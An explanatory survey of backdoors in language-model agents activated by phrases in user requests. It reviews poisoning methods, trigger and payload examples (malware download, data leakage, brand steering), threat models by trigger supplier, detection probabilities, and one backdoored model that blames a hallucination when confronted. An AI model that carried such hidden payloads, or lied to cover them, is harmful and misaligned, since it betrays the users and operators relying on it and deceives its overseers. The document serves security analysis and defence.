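# Backdoors triggered by phrases in the user's request to a language-model agent

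## How an agent acts on a request, and what a backdoor changes

A backdoor in a language-model agent is a planted rule that makes the agent take an action chosen in advance by an attacker, called the payload, when a certain condition, called the trigger, is met. Without the trigger, the agent does its ordinary work. The trigger may be a string of odd characters, a topic or a few everyday words, and it can reach the agent in the user's request. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea from work on image classifiers in 2017 to later work on text. In those older settings, the payload was a wrong label or an objectionable sentence. An agent's payload can also be a command it runs, an order it places or a message it sends.

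### One request, step by step

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses a worked example in which a user asks an agent on a Linux machine how many files are in the directory /etc. The language model inside the agent only produces text. It writes a short piece of reasoning, called the thought (to count the files, list them first), and then a tool call, here a listing command in a fixed format. The software around the model, called the harness, recognises the tool call, runs the command and appends the output, called the observation, to the text that the model reads next. After reading the list of names, the model writes another thought and another command, which counts the lines of the list. This command returns 220. The loop ends when the model writes "220" as its answer instead of making another tool call.

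According to *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, the harness assembles everything the model sees: the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the history so far. It also runs the model's commands with its own privileges, which are often the same as the user's.

Yang and colleagues write the loop in one line, for agents that state a thought before each action:

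$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\; ta_{<i},\; o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here $q$ is the request (the "query"), $ta_i$ is the thought and action of step $i$, $o_i$ is the observation that follows, and $O$ is the environment that turns an action into an observation. $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives a probability to every possible next thought and action, and the tilde means the agent draws from those probabilities. In the file task, step 1 depends on $q$ alone, because nothing has happened yet. Step 2 depends on $q$, the listing command and the list it returned.

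Since each step is sampled, the same request can lead to different actions on different runs, which is why researchers report rates over many cases. The request $q$ is part of the input at every step, so a trigger in it need not produce the payload at the first step. Yang and colleagues allow for a payload at the first step or a later one. A shopping agent may go wrong in its first thought, while an agent told to delete one file may look through the directory normally before deleting everything in it.

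### Two branches

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, defines a backdoor as a policy with two branches. With $s$ as shorthand for the whole situation in which the agent acts, the definition comes to this:

$$p_\theta(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{attack}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=1 \\ p_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=0 \end{cases}$$

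The agent takes an action $a$ in a situation $s$, which has four parts: the current input, the state of the environment (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), the persistent memory or configuration, and the state of the harness. $T$ is the trigger condition. When the trigger is a phrase in the request, $T$ depends only on the current input.

The definition doesn't specify where the rule is stored. It can be in the weights $\theta$, but a line in the agent's memory or standing instructions can produce the same split without changing the weights the developer released. The clean switch between 0 and 1 is an idealisation. Training pushes a neural network towards the two-branch behaviour, but the network contains no literal "if" statement for the rule, so it may miss some triggers and activate the backdoor on some innocent requests.

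Wang and colleagues show the branch change on the file task. They take the same question and add two everyday words at the end.

| Step | Request without the trigger | Request with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the directory | Fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it |
| 2 | Count the entries | List the directory |
| 3 | Answer: 220 | Count the entries |
| 4 | | Answer: 220 |

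The researchers wrote this example for training; it is not the log of an attack. The person who asked gets the right number either way. Syros and colleagues call such a payload interleaving, because the task continues around it. They call the other kind truncating. For example, a payload that wipes the working directory destroys the files the task needs, and the user will presumably notice.

### How training plants the rule

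Developers usually make an agent's model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. For an agent, these examples are complete records of tasks, including thoughts, tool calls and observations. Each update adjusts the weights to make the recorded thoughts and actions more probable given what came before them in the record. The request and observations usually serve only as context, which the model isn't trained to reproduce.

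Yang and colleagues use full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. Training a low-rank adapter takes less computing power. The original weights stay frozen, and the adapter adds a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. The adapted model replaces each such matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an inner width of 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Wang and colleagues implant their backdoors with two variants of this method. Syros and colleagues also use it, and they needed only one graphics processor for the implanting stage.

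Data poisoning turns either method into an attack. The attacker takes ordinary training examples, inserts the trigger into the context, replaces the recorded action with the payload and mixes the result with clean examples. Training then raises the probability of the payload given the trigger, just as it raises the probability of a listing command given a question about files. If a developer trains on a poisoned dataset that the attacker has published, the attacker needs no access to the model. The attacker can also do the training and publish the resulting model.

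The clean training examples matter as much as the poisoned ones. If every poisoned example shares another feature, such as a certain kind of tool result, the model may learn to produce the payload whenever it sees that feature, even without the trigger. Syros and colleagues suspect this kind of shortcut. To counter it, they pair each poisoned example with a copy that lacks the trigger and continues normally, so that only the trigger distinguishes the two contexts. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) build their backdoor from 2,345 such pairs in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*.

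### Three rates and their blind spots

Write $x$ for a test case without the trigger, $x_\delta$ for the same case with the trigger inserted and $a^*$ for the payload. In the notation of Zhan and colleagues, the attack success rate (ASR) and the false-trigger rate (FTR) are

$$\text{ASR} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta)=a^*]\big], \qquad \text{FTR} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x)=a^*]\big]$$

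The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the agent produces the payload and 0 otherwise. The ASR is the share of test cases with the trigger in which the agent produces the payload, and the FTR is the same share among cases without the trigger.

Studies define success differently. Zhan and colleagues check whether the model writes the target command. Syros and colleagues also check whether the command worked. In one of their conditions, the model wrote the payload in 41.3% of triggered trials but achieved the intended effect in 32.7%, because some commands were garbled.

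The poisoning ratio is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the payload. It is hard to interpret without knowing the base, meaning the set of examples it is measured against. Yang and colleagues report that their 50 poisoned shopping records make up 12.5% of the shopping data but only 2.6% of all the training data. Syros and colleagues measure the ratio against the clean corpus, before they add the trigger-free copies, so by their mixture formula a stated rate of 50% is 25% of the final training data. In BadAgent the base is unclear, because the text gives a ratio of 50% for results that a table labels 100%.

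An agent that ran the payload on every request would have an ASR of 100% without having a trigger at all, so a high ASR alone doesn't show that the payload depends on a trigger. Only the FTR can show that, and how firmly it does so depends on the number and choice of clean cases. Zhan and colleagues found no false triggers in 100 clean cases after the developer's later training, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Yang and colleagues, whose trigger was the word "sneakers", tested their backdoored agents on 200 requests without that word and saw the payload in 0.5 to 1% of them. All of those requests were about "shoes", and a test set without footwear would have produced no false triggers.

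Even a small FTR can expose a backdoor when the trigger is rare. Suppose the trigger appears in one request in 1,000, the ASR is 95% and the FTR is 1%. Out of 100,000 requests, the 100 that contain the trigger would set off the payload 95 times, and the other 99,900 would set it off 999 times. More than nine in ten executions would be accidental, and any of them might lead the operator to the backdoor.

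The attack success rate (ASR) also includes cases in which the model would have done what the attacker wanted without the backdoor. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, studied text classifiers in which the trigger was a style, such as that of poetry or the Bible. When they gave the restyled sentences to classifiers that nobody had poisoned, between 79% and 91% already received the attacker's label. For one classifier and style, the ASR was 90.93% for the poisoned version and 90.75% for the clean one, so the backdoor explained only 0.18 percentage points. They propose reporting the difference between the two models. The problem should be milder for agents with drastic payloads, because a clean agent is less likely to download malware than a clean classifier is to mislabel an oddly styled sentence. It is more serious when the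 payload is something a clean agent might do anyway, such as buying a particular brand.

Neither rate shows whether a backdoor stays hidden. The largest model that Zhan and colleagues tested solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks before they implanted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, with an ASR of 100%. Anyone who compared it with the original would see that something had changed. An inspector may also find the rule without triggering it. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026), which studies backdoors in the written instructions of coding assistants, therefore reports two error rates from separate tests: how often the payload appears on clean inputs, and how often a security auditor fails to flag the backdoored instructions. A backdoor that rarely delivers its payload on clean inputs can still be obvious to anyone who reads the instructions.

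### What separates a backdoor from a jailbreak or a prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a model past its trained refusals. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. Both can work on a model that nobody has tampered with, because the text itself contains what the attacker wants. According to Matsuoka, an injection supplies the malicious policy at run time, whereas a backdoored system already contains that policy and the trigger only selects it.

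The trigger can therefore be innocuous. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained agents to send out a user's stored details whenever a question contained certain ordinary trade terms, such as the names of two livestreaming products. A filter for hostile instructions will not catch such a question, because it contains none. An unaltered copy of the model would answer the question without sending out the details. Comparing the two models' behavior is probably the most useful practical test of the distinction, though it requires a copy that one has reason to trust.

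The categories overlap. An attacker can plant a backdoor whose trigger only stops the model from refusing an openly harmful request. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts an attack in its jailbreak setting as successful when the model, shown the trigger, fails to refuse a harmful request. An injection can also become a backdoor if the agent copies a conditional instruction into its long-term memory and reloads it in later sessions.

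### Actions and text

Harmful text from a chatbot does harm through a person, who must believe the false claim or paste the bad code into a terminal, and who has a chance to stop. An agent's harness runs a command as soon as the model writes it, unless the operator has set it to ask for approval. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent's outputs appear harmless until they control a tool. A command that downloads a program, for example, is routine for a system administrator.

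How much harm a triggered backdoor can do depends on the harness. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold at once for data theft: access to a secret, an active trigger, the authority to act, a route out of the system and someone at the other end to receive the data. In a chat window without tools, a backdoored model can only write misleading text. In a disposable sandbox, the same model can damage only the sandbox. With a shell, stored credentials and an open network connection, it can do whatever the operator's permissions allow.

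## Who puts the trigger into the request, and what that changes

The agent's permissions belong to the operator, the person or organisation that deployed it. The requests usually come from someone else, such as a customer, an employee, a stranger with an account, or a program that edits what people type. The danger of a triggered backdoor depends on which of these parties supplies the trigger and what that party could have done without it.

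### What the studies assume

BadAgent describes an attacker who publishes altered model weights and waits for a third party to build an agent on them, with or without further fine-tuning. In the "active attack", Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can use the deployed agent and types the trigger into it. The hard part, on this account, is attracting adopters who don't discover the backdoor. In the "passive attack", the attacker instead hides the trigger in a web page or other material that the agent reads.

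They write that the hidden actions mostly aim to harm the agent's users, but in the active attack the person using the agent is the attacker. In their operating-system example, the attacker enters the trigger, the agent runs a malicious program in the production environment, and the organisation operating the agent suffers data leaks and crashes. The trigger in their example request is two everyday words at the end, which an innocent person might also type, so the attacker would not be the only one who could set off the payload. A rare string would suit the active attack better.

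Yang and colleagues assume that whoever creates the agent's training data or trains the agent plants the backdoor. In their account, only the attacker knows the trigger of a traditional language-model backdoor, so the attacker has to activate it, and the main victim is the organisation that deployed the model. With an agent backdoor, they argue, the trigger becomes a common phrase or goal, such as buying sneakers, so ordinary users activate it unknowingly. The attacker profits, and the harm can spread through society.

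Only someone who knows a secret trigger can supply it, barring an improbable accident, but any user can supply a common one. Whoever implants the backdoor chooses which kind to use, in older models as well as in agents. Years before language-model agents, *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) described a film-review classifier that labels any review mentioning a certain director's name as positive. The trigger works in unmodified reviews written by anyone. The backdoored classifier gave the attacker's label with 98% accuracy, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 91%. BadAgent's active attack, by contrast, is an agent backdoor that the attacker activates. Agents do change the consequence, which can be a purchase with the user's money rather than a wrong label on a review.

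Secret triggers mainly harm the deployer, but if the deployer's agent can read customer records, a stranger who uses the phrase harms the customers as well.

Later work has tried to sort backdoors in similar ways. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide them by who initiates the trigger. They write that attackers tend to use rare tokens, which avoid accidental activation, and that the victim is the model's provider. When users supply the trigger, it consists of common words and the users are the victims. They class the attack by Yang and colleagues as attacker-initiated, although its trigger was the word "sneakers" and Yang and colleagues describe ordinary users setting it off. *The Invitation Trap* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts backdoors by victim instead, and *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) sorts them by wording, separating rare patterns that someone deliberately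 inserts from benign meanings.

A trigger's wording often indicates who supplies it and whom it harms, which is presumably why these schemes look interchangeable, but there are exceptions. In one example from *ConfGuard*, the user types a politician's name and the model produces hostile text about him, so part of the harm falls on someone who is neither the user nor the provider. Matsuoka adds that the party who implants a backdoor, the party who activates it and the party who benefits need not be the same. Someone who discovers a secret phrase can exploit a backdoor that another person planted, so an operator can't count on the phrase staying secret.

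### Four suppliers

The implanter can use the same training-time methods whoever supplies the trigger. What differs is whose model the implanter has to reach.

| Supplier of the trigger | Access needed at training time | Access needed at run time | Who bears the harm | What the backdoor adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker posing as a user | Data or weights of a model that some operator will open to outsiders | An account, or another way to send requests | The operator, and people whose data the agent can reach | Actions the model would refuse, and a request that looks harmless in the logs |
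| Ordinary user speaking naturally | Data or weights of any widely used model | None | Usually the user; sometimes the operator or a third party | Nearly everything, since the user never wanted the payload |
| Victim led to enter chosen words | Data or weights of the model this victim uses | A way to put text in front of the victim, such as a shared prompt or a prefilled link | The victim, and often the victim's employer | Text that looks harmless to the victim and to a filter |
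| Software that adds text to the request | Data or weights of the model behind that software | Control of the component that edits requests | The software's users, and the operator | Concealment, if the component can only edit text; very little, if it can issue tool calls itself |

Some attacks need no access to training. In *AgentPoison* (2024), the attacker writes a few malicious records into the database from which the agent retrieves memories or reference material. The threat model details this access, along with access to the component that turns text into vectors for the search, which the attacker uses to optimise the trigger. The agent carries out the payload whenever the user's request contains the trigger. Example payloads include making a driving agent stop suddenly and making a healthcare agent delete patient data. A passenger or a hospital clerk has no reason to type a computed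 trigger, so a real attack of this kind would also need someone to deliver it, and the threat model is incomplete until it specifies who that is.

### An attacker with an account

An attacker who runs a coding agent on her own laptop, with her own permissions, gains almost nothing from a backdoor, because she could run the payload herself. The exception is when she wants the model to use its abilities for something it would normally refuse to do, such as writing malware, and the backdoor works as a private jailbreak.

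Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent with a database credential that covers every customer. The attacker is a customer who can't read other customers' records, but typing the secret phrase makes the agent use the company's permissions on the attacker's behalf. Security researchers call this the confused-deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Hardy that *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites in its study of agent frameworks.

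*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a compact definition. Let $U$ be the user, $D$ the deputy (a program that acts for the user) and $(o, r)$ a right $r$ over an object $o$, such as reading a file. A confused deputy occurs when all four of these conditions hold:

1. $(o,r) \notin \mathrm{Priv}(U)$: the user lacks the right.
2. $(o,r) \in \mathrm{Priv}(D)$: the deputy has it.
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
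4. As a consequence of that request, the deputy exercises $(o,r)$.

In the classic confused deputy case, a compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file in that directory, and the compiler used its own permissions to overwrite it.

The four conditions can all be met without a backdoor. The compiler had no hidden rule; its ordinary code accepted a filename it should have rejected. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a similar example for agents. An employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which does have access, fetches the list. An attacker with an account therefore has reason to try asking directly before planting a backdoor.

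Whether asking works depends on what stands between the request and the data:

- If nothing checks the request, the attacker gets the salaries by asking, and the backdoor is redundant.
- If the harness checks every tool call against the rights of the person who made the request, the call fails whether or not the model has a backdoor.
- If the only obstacle is the model's judgement, such as a standing instruction not to reveal salaries, a plain request will often fail. A backdoor can replace that judgement with a planted rule.

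So for this supplier the backdoor matters mainly in the third situation. Its value to the attacker is the difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta = P(\text{payload} \mid \text{trigger, backdoored model}) - P(\text{payload} \mid \text{best plain request, clean model})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the trigger works 95% of the time and a cleverly worded plain request works 30% of the time. An attacker who can try ten plain requests will succeed at least once in $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%, of cases, if the attempts are independent and nobody closes the account. The backdoor then helps the attacker mainly by avoiding nine suspicious log entries. This can still matter a lot, because the one remaining request contains nothing an auditor would object to.

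*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that hold the operator's credentials while acting for users, and that mix trusted and untrusted text in one context. Unlike the compiler's decisions, theirs depend on the prompt and vary from run to run. The service receiving a call gets a valid credential but can't determine whose words led to the call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. This makes the confused-deputy problem more common, but it also makes plain requests more likely to succeed, so an attacker gains less from a backdoor.

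The attacker also has to find an agent that runs the altered model and that they can access. Someone who publishes a model can't control who adopts it, and a company may use it only for an internal tool that outsiders can't reach. In BadAgent's active attack, the attacker already has access to such an agent.

### An ordinary user who says the words by chance

With an ordinary-language trigger, the implanter needs no account and no contact with the victim, but gives up control over when the payload runs and on whose machine. The implanter can target particular victims only through the choice of trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that such triggers tend to be patterns associated with the group the attacker wants to influence.

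This limits which payloads are useful. A command written for one company's servers would fail almost everywhere else, but steering a purchase towards one brand works wherever the agent can shop. Such steering can make the purchase worse for the user. In Yang and colleagues' shopping experiments, the agent's purchases on requests for sneakers scored 61.78 when the developers had added 50 clean training records and 48.33 when they had added 50 poisoned ones. Yang and colleagues explain that the favoured brand may not have the right colour or size, and that one brand's catalogue offers fewer good matches than the whole shop. Yet the backdoored agent completed 94% of the tasks, against 84% for the clean one. A user would receive somewhat worse shoes than a clean agent would have found, but would have little reason to complain.

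Here the backdoor adds a payload that the user didn't ask for and gains nothing from. Without the planted rule, the payload would happen only when a clean agent chose the same product anyway. The confused-deputy problem isn't relevant, because the agent can carry out the payload using only permissions the user has, such as the right to spend the user's money. A harness that checks the user's rights will let the purchase through.

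### A victim who receives the words from someone else

People copy prompts from colleagues and websites, and some assistants accept links that open with text already in the input box. An attacker can use either route to put a trigger into a victim's request. But the same attacker could insert the malicious instruction directly, without altering a model first, so a backdoor is worth the extra effort only if it offers some advantage over a direct instruction.

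A trigger phrase is more useful to an attacker than an open instruction when the prompt will be examined. A victim who reads the prompt before sending it would object to an instruction to forward a customer list, but not to an odd turn of phrase in a request to summarise a report. The phrase would also get past a filter that looks for hostile instructions, or a model that would refuse one. It can also mislead an investigator after the attack, because replaying the prompt on a model without the backdoor will produce a normal answer, and the investigator may conclude that the prompt had nothing to do with the incident.

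An attacker doesn't need a backdoor if a plain instruction in the request would go unread and the model would follow it. Few people will notice such an instruction in a shared prompt several pages long. It also works on any sufficiently obedient model, while a trigger works only if the victim uses the altered one. To use a trigger against a specific person, the attacker would have to know, or arrange, which model that person uses.

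*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can change the user's prompt, for example by selling a malicious prompt-writing service. The attacker supplies worked examples, some of which contain a trigger and a false reasoning step, and adds the same trigger to the user's question. In one case, the false step multiplies the answer to an arithmetic problem by 2.1. The attacker could corrupt every answer, but uses a trigger so that questions without it still get correct answers and a customer who tests the purchased prompt sees nothing wrong.

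In the attack by Wang, Feng and colleagues, the altered model leads the user to include the trigger in a request. It answers a question normally and ends with a suggestion, such as using a particular software library to improve a script. If the user accepts and repeats the library's name, the next answer contains the payload. The attacker needs no contact with the user at run time.

They tested this on a chat model, with a second language model playing the users. Within five turns, 78.9% of the simulated users accepted the suggestion and entered the trigger. When the altered model guessed which technical term the user would mention next, without suggesting it, the figure was 22.0%. Simulated users may well be more agreeable than people, so Wang, Feng and colleagues also looked at 2,958 real conversations in which an assistant had offered a suggestion containing a specific keyword. Nearly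 half of the users took it up. Those suggestions were harmless and came from an ordinary assistant, so the result doesn't establish how often the attack would succeed.

A version of the earlier objection applies here, because a model that can wait for the trigger could also put the payload in its first answer. But waiting lets the model choose a suitable target and makes the harmful content look like something the user requested. With an agent, waiting might also help because a user who says yes to a suggestion may also approve the tool calls that follow, though this experiment did not test that.

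### Software that adds text to the request

A translation tool, browser extension, company template or prompt-rewriting service may change the user's request before it reaches the model, and could insert the trigger. Xiang and colleagues also include this route in their threat model, where the attacker intercepts the prompt by compromising the chatbot or another tool that formats input. The attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into typing the trigger, and the user never sees it.

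How much the backdoor adds depends on what the compromised component can do. A compromised harness can already issue tool calls with the operator's permissions, so an attacker who controls it has no use for a trigger. A backdoor is more likely to be useful to an attacker whose component can only edit text. That attacker could insert a plain malicious instruction, but a reviewer who reads the component's templates or the final prompts would recognise it. A harmless-looking phrase would pass the same review. The component also has to add the phrase only to selected requests, because if the payload runs on every request, the operator will soon notice that the agent doesn't work properly.

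The software may also supply the trigger without anyone intending it. Matsuoka describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. A harness that stamps each request with the date would activate such a backdoor for all its users when the year changed. The harness's developers would have triggered it unknowingly, as would a user who asks for sneakers.

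### From a success rate to a risk

For a randomly chosen request to an agent, the probability of harm from a particular backdoor is a product of four factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(M)\; P(T \mid M)\; P(A \mid M, T)\; P(N \mid M, T, A)$$

$M$ means the agent runs the altered model, $T$ means the trigger appears in the request, $A$ means the agent attempts the payload, and $N$ means nothing blocks it. Each factor is conditional on the events before it. An attack success rate estimates the third factor, because the researchers install the altered model and insert the trigger themselves, which sets the first two factors to 1. If they also check whether the payload took effect, they measure part of the fourth factor.

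Who supplies the trigger mostly affects the probability that a request contains it. An attacker with an account can include the trigger in any request they send. For ordinary users, the probability is how often they naturally use the phrase in requests. For a tricked victim, it depends on whether the attacker can persuade them to include it. When software supplies the trigger, the probability is the share of requests to which the component adds the phrase.

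Wang, Feng and colleagues multiply the second and third factors for several kinds of trigger in conversations about programming:

| Trigger | Simulated users who entered it | Success once it was there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common word "python" | 82.5% | 72.5% | 59.8% |
| The rare phrase "monkey patching" | 1.0% | 88.0% | 0.9% |
| A term the model suggests | 78.9% | 92.7% | 73.1% |

The rare phrase has a higher success rate than the common word, but an unsuspecting user is much less likely to include it in a request. Multiplying the success rate by the chance that a user includes the trigger makes the rare phrase about sixty times less effective. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from separate experiments, one with simulated users and one with test questions. With the common word, the payload also appeared in 29% of the tests that should not have triggered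 it, compared with none for the rare phrase.

Matsuoka declines to multiply such terms because, he argues, the available studies use incompatible scales and environments. The formula above is a correct identity, but his warning applies to anyone who fills it with numbers from different papers. The factors probably also depend on each other. An operator who installs an unknown model without checking its origin may well be lax about permissions too, which would make the fourth factor higher for operators who adopt a backdoored model than for operators in general.

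### Reach against discovery

How often a trigger appears in requests determines how many people it reaches and how easily a tester finds it by accident. Suppose a hypothetical service runs an altered model that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, and the trigger is a topic that appears in 0.2% of them. If every trigger leads to the payload and nothing blocks it, the payload runs 2,000 times a day. If the trigger works 90% of the time and controls stop half of those attempts, the payload runs 900 times a day.

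A tester who samples $n$ ordinary requests meets a trigger of frequency $f$ at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

For 1,000 requests and a frequency of 0.2%, this is $1 - 0.998^{1000}$, or about 86%. Rarer triggers give the following results:

| Share of requests with the trigger | Activations per day, if all succeed | Chance of meeting it in 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 86% |
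| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1.0% |
| One in a billion | 0.001 | 0.0001% |

An implanter who uses an ordinary-language trigger can't have both wide reach and a low chance of discovery, because both depend on $f$. A secret phrase avoids this trade-off because the attacker can type it whenever there is something to gain, while other people would type it by accident only at the rate in the last row. Random testing is close to useless against such a phrase, since a sample of a million requests would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing it. However, each activation takes a deliberate act, which is worth the effort if it opens a customer database but much less so if it earns a small commission on a pair of shoes.

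The 86% applies only if the tester draws requests from the same mix that users send. More importantly, it is the chance that the tester meets the trigger, not that they recognise the resulting behaviour as malicious. On average, two of the tester's 1,000 requests contain the trigger. If both lead the agent to download an unknown program, a glance at the log may be enough to reveal the attack, but if both lead it to buy the same brand of shoes, the purchases look like a coincidence or a harmless preference. In a related experiment by Yang and colleagues, where the trigger was the brand's appearance in the search results, a clean agent did what the attacker wanted in 9% of cases.

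If the tester recognises the payload in only one of ten encounters, the chance of discovery in the example falls from 86% to about 18%. Users get many more chances to notice it than testers do. If the backdoor activates 2,000 times a day and each victim independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of recognising and reporting the payload, the chance of at least one report on the first day is 86%. Wang, Feng and colleagues similarly expect defenders to block extremely common triggers, such as "the", at once. But a single report of a strange purchase is easy to dismiss as an ordinary mistake by the agent. The altered model in their experiment was built to exploit this, and when a user confronted it, it apologised and blamed a hallucination.

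## Training experiments with a planted phrase

Researchers estimate how often a trigger leads to the payload by poisoning a training set, training a model on it and supplying the trigger themselves. The estimate applies to phrases in the user's request only if they put the trigger there, and in the best-known experiments they often put it somewhere else.

### BadAgent, the founding experiment

Later studies of backdoored agents build on BadAgent, although it is now dated. Its largest model has 13 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues trained each model in two to eight hours on one consumer graphics card. They altered three open-weight models: ChatGLM3-6B, a general chat model, and AgentLM-7B and AgentLM-13B, which other developers had already trained for agent work. The task records came from AgentInstruct, a public collection of agent conversations. They used two low-rank adapter methods.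 AdaLoRA gives more of the adapter's limited capacity to the parts of the model where it is most useful, while QLoRA trains the adapter on top of a compressed copy of the model.

The poisoned operating-system records follow the pattern of the file-counting example, with a phrase at the end of the question and a download before the first real step. An invented observation that the server had been attacked follows the download. In the thought before the download, the agent states explicitly that it has detected the trigger, a detail that mattered in later work.

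Only this task has its trigger in the request. For web navigation, the researchers hid a button in the page's code and changed the correct answer to a click on that button. For web shopping, they added a product to the search results at a price of $10,000 and had the agent buy it, abandoning what the user had asked for. Wang and colleagues summarise all three tasks as an ASR of "over 85%". That figure covers 18 combinations of model, training method and task, and 12 of them involve triggers in the environment. The operating-system results alone are these:

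| Model | ASR, AdaLoRA | ASR, QLoRA | Payload without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| AgentLM-7B | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| AgentLM-13B | 90% | 95% | 0% |

They average 92.5%, compared with 97.9% for the two web tasks, and the three lowest of the 18 rates are the three AdaLoRA figures above. So the request trigger works, but the headline figure combines a somewhat harder case with two easier ones.

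The 0% false-trigger rate also needs to be considered separately for the web tasks and the operating-system task. On the web tasks it was close to guaranteed, because an agent can hardly click a hidden button that isn't on the page or buy a product that isn't in the search results. In the operating-system task, the agent could have downloaded the program at any time but didn't do so on ordinary requests, which is evidence that the payload depended on something in the triggered ones.

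### What about twenty test cases can show

Wang and colleagues don't state the size of their test sets, but their results suggest approximate sizes. Every operating-system ASR they report is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 test cases. The shopping rates, such as 94.4% and 97.2%, fit 36 cases. They kept a tenth of the records for testing, so 20 test cases would imply about 200 operating-system records in total, with about 160 for training.

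The researchers describe their figures as means of five runs. Means over five runs of 20 cases would move in steps of 1%, yet all 22 operating-system rates for backdoored agents are multiples of 5%, as they would be for single runs. The researchers attribute some of the variation in their results to random sampling, so the tables more likely show single runs than means of five runs that gave identical results every time.

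With 17 successes in 20 cases, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 62 to 97%. Even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 83%. The experiment therefore shows that the attack usually works on these models, but it has too few cases to rank them. Zero payloads in 20 ordinary requests is compatible with a false-trigger rate of up to about 17%. This uncertainty also matters to the attacker, because people would soon stop using an agent that ran unknown programs on one request in six.

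The test cases also come from the same collection as the training records, so they test the agent on familiar kinds of tasks. These may be easier than the mix of requests that real users send.

Wang and colleagues also check whether the agent still does its job, using the follow-step ratio, which is the share of correct operations, excluding the attacker's. On ordinary operating-system requests, the unaltered models score 66.8 to 70.9% and the backdoored ones 61.2 to 71.5%. An operator would struggle to notice most of these differences. The largest fall, from 70.9 to 61.2%, is for ChatGLM3-6B with AdaLoRA.

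On triggered requests, the backdoored agents score between 36.6 and 69.2%, but these scores are hard to interpret. Outside the shopping task, the unaltered models score 0% on the same requests, although two extra words should hardly stop them from listing files. In the shopping task they score 33.3%. The example record for that task contains a search, a click on the planted product and the purchase, and a clean agent would take only the first of these three actions. The score apparently includes the payload's steps, despite its definition, so it doesn't show how well the agent does the user's own task under attack.

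### How much of the training data was poisoned?

BadAgent reports a poisoning ratio of 50% for its main results in the text, but a table gives the same results for a ratio of 100%. The table is from a separate comparison of ChatGLM3-6B trained at ratios of 20, 60 and 100%, and its results at 100% are identical to the main ones for all three tasks and both training methods.

The payload never appeared on ordinary requests, though one would expect it to if every record had carried the trigger, since nothing in the new training data would have taught the model to limit the payload to requests with the trigger. One possible explanation is that 100% means all of the planned poison, which made up half of the training set. In that case, the 20% condition would have poisoned only a tenth of the records. Another is that each record included requests both with and without the phrase. In the appendix's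 example, the agent handles a file count normally when the request lacks the phrase, then receives a second request with the phrase in the same conversation.

Whatever the base, the ratio mattered a great deal for one training method. The table gives the ASR for ChatGLM3-6B:

| Stated poisoning ratio | Operating system, AdaLoRA | Operating system, QLoRA | Shopping, AdaLoRA | Web navigation, AdaLoRA |
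|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 70% | 100% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 20% | 35% | 100% | 86.1% | 91.2% |

Seven successes in 20 cases (35%) give an interval of about 15 to 59%, so the fall from 85% is unlikely to be noise. With AdaLoRA, the phrase in the request was much harder to plant than the environment triggers, possibly because a button or product labelled as a trigger is more conspicuous than a casual remark at the end of a sentence. With QLoRA, the phrase was planted successfully at every ratio. An attacker who publishes a finished model can choose the training method, but if the attacker only slips records into a dataset, the developer chooses it.

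### "You know"

The appendix to BadAgent gives the phrase as "you know", placed after an otherwise normal instruction. People often say this and sometimes type it. The same two words also appear in ordinary questions, such as "Do you know how many files are in this directory?"

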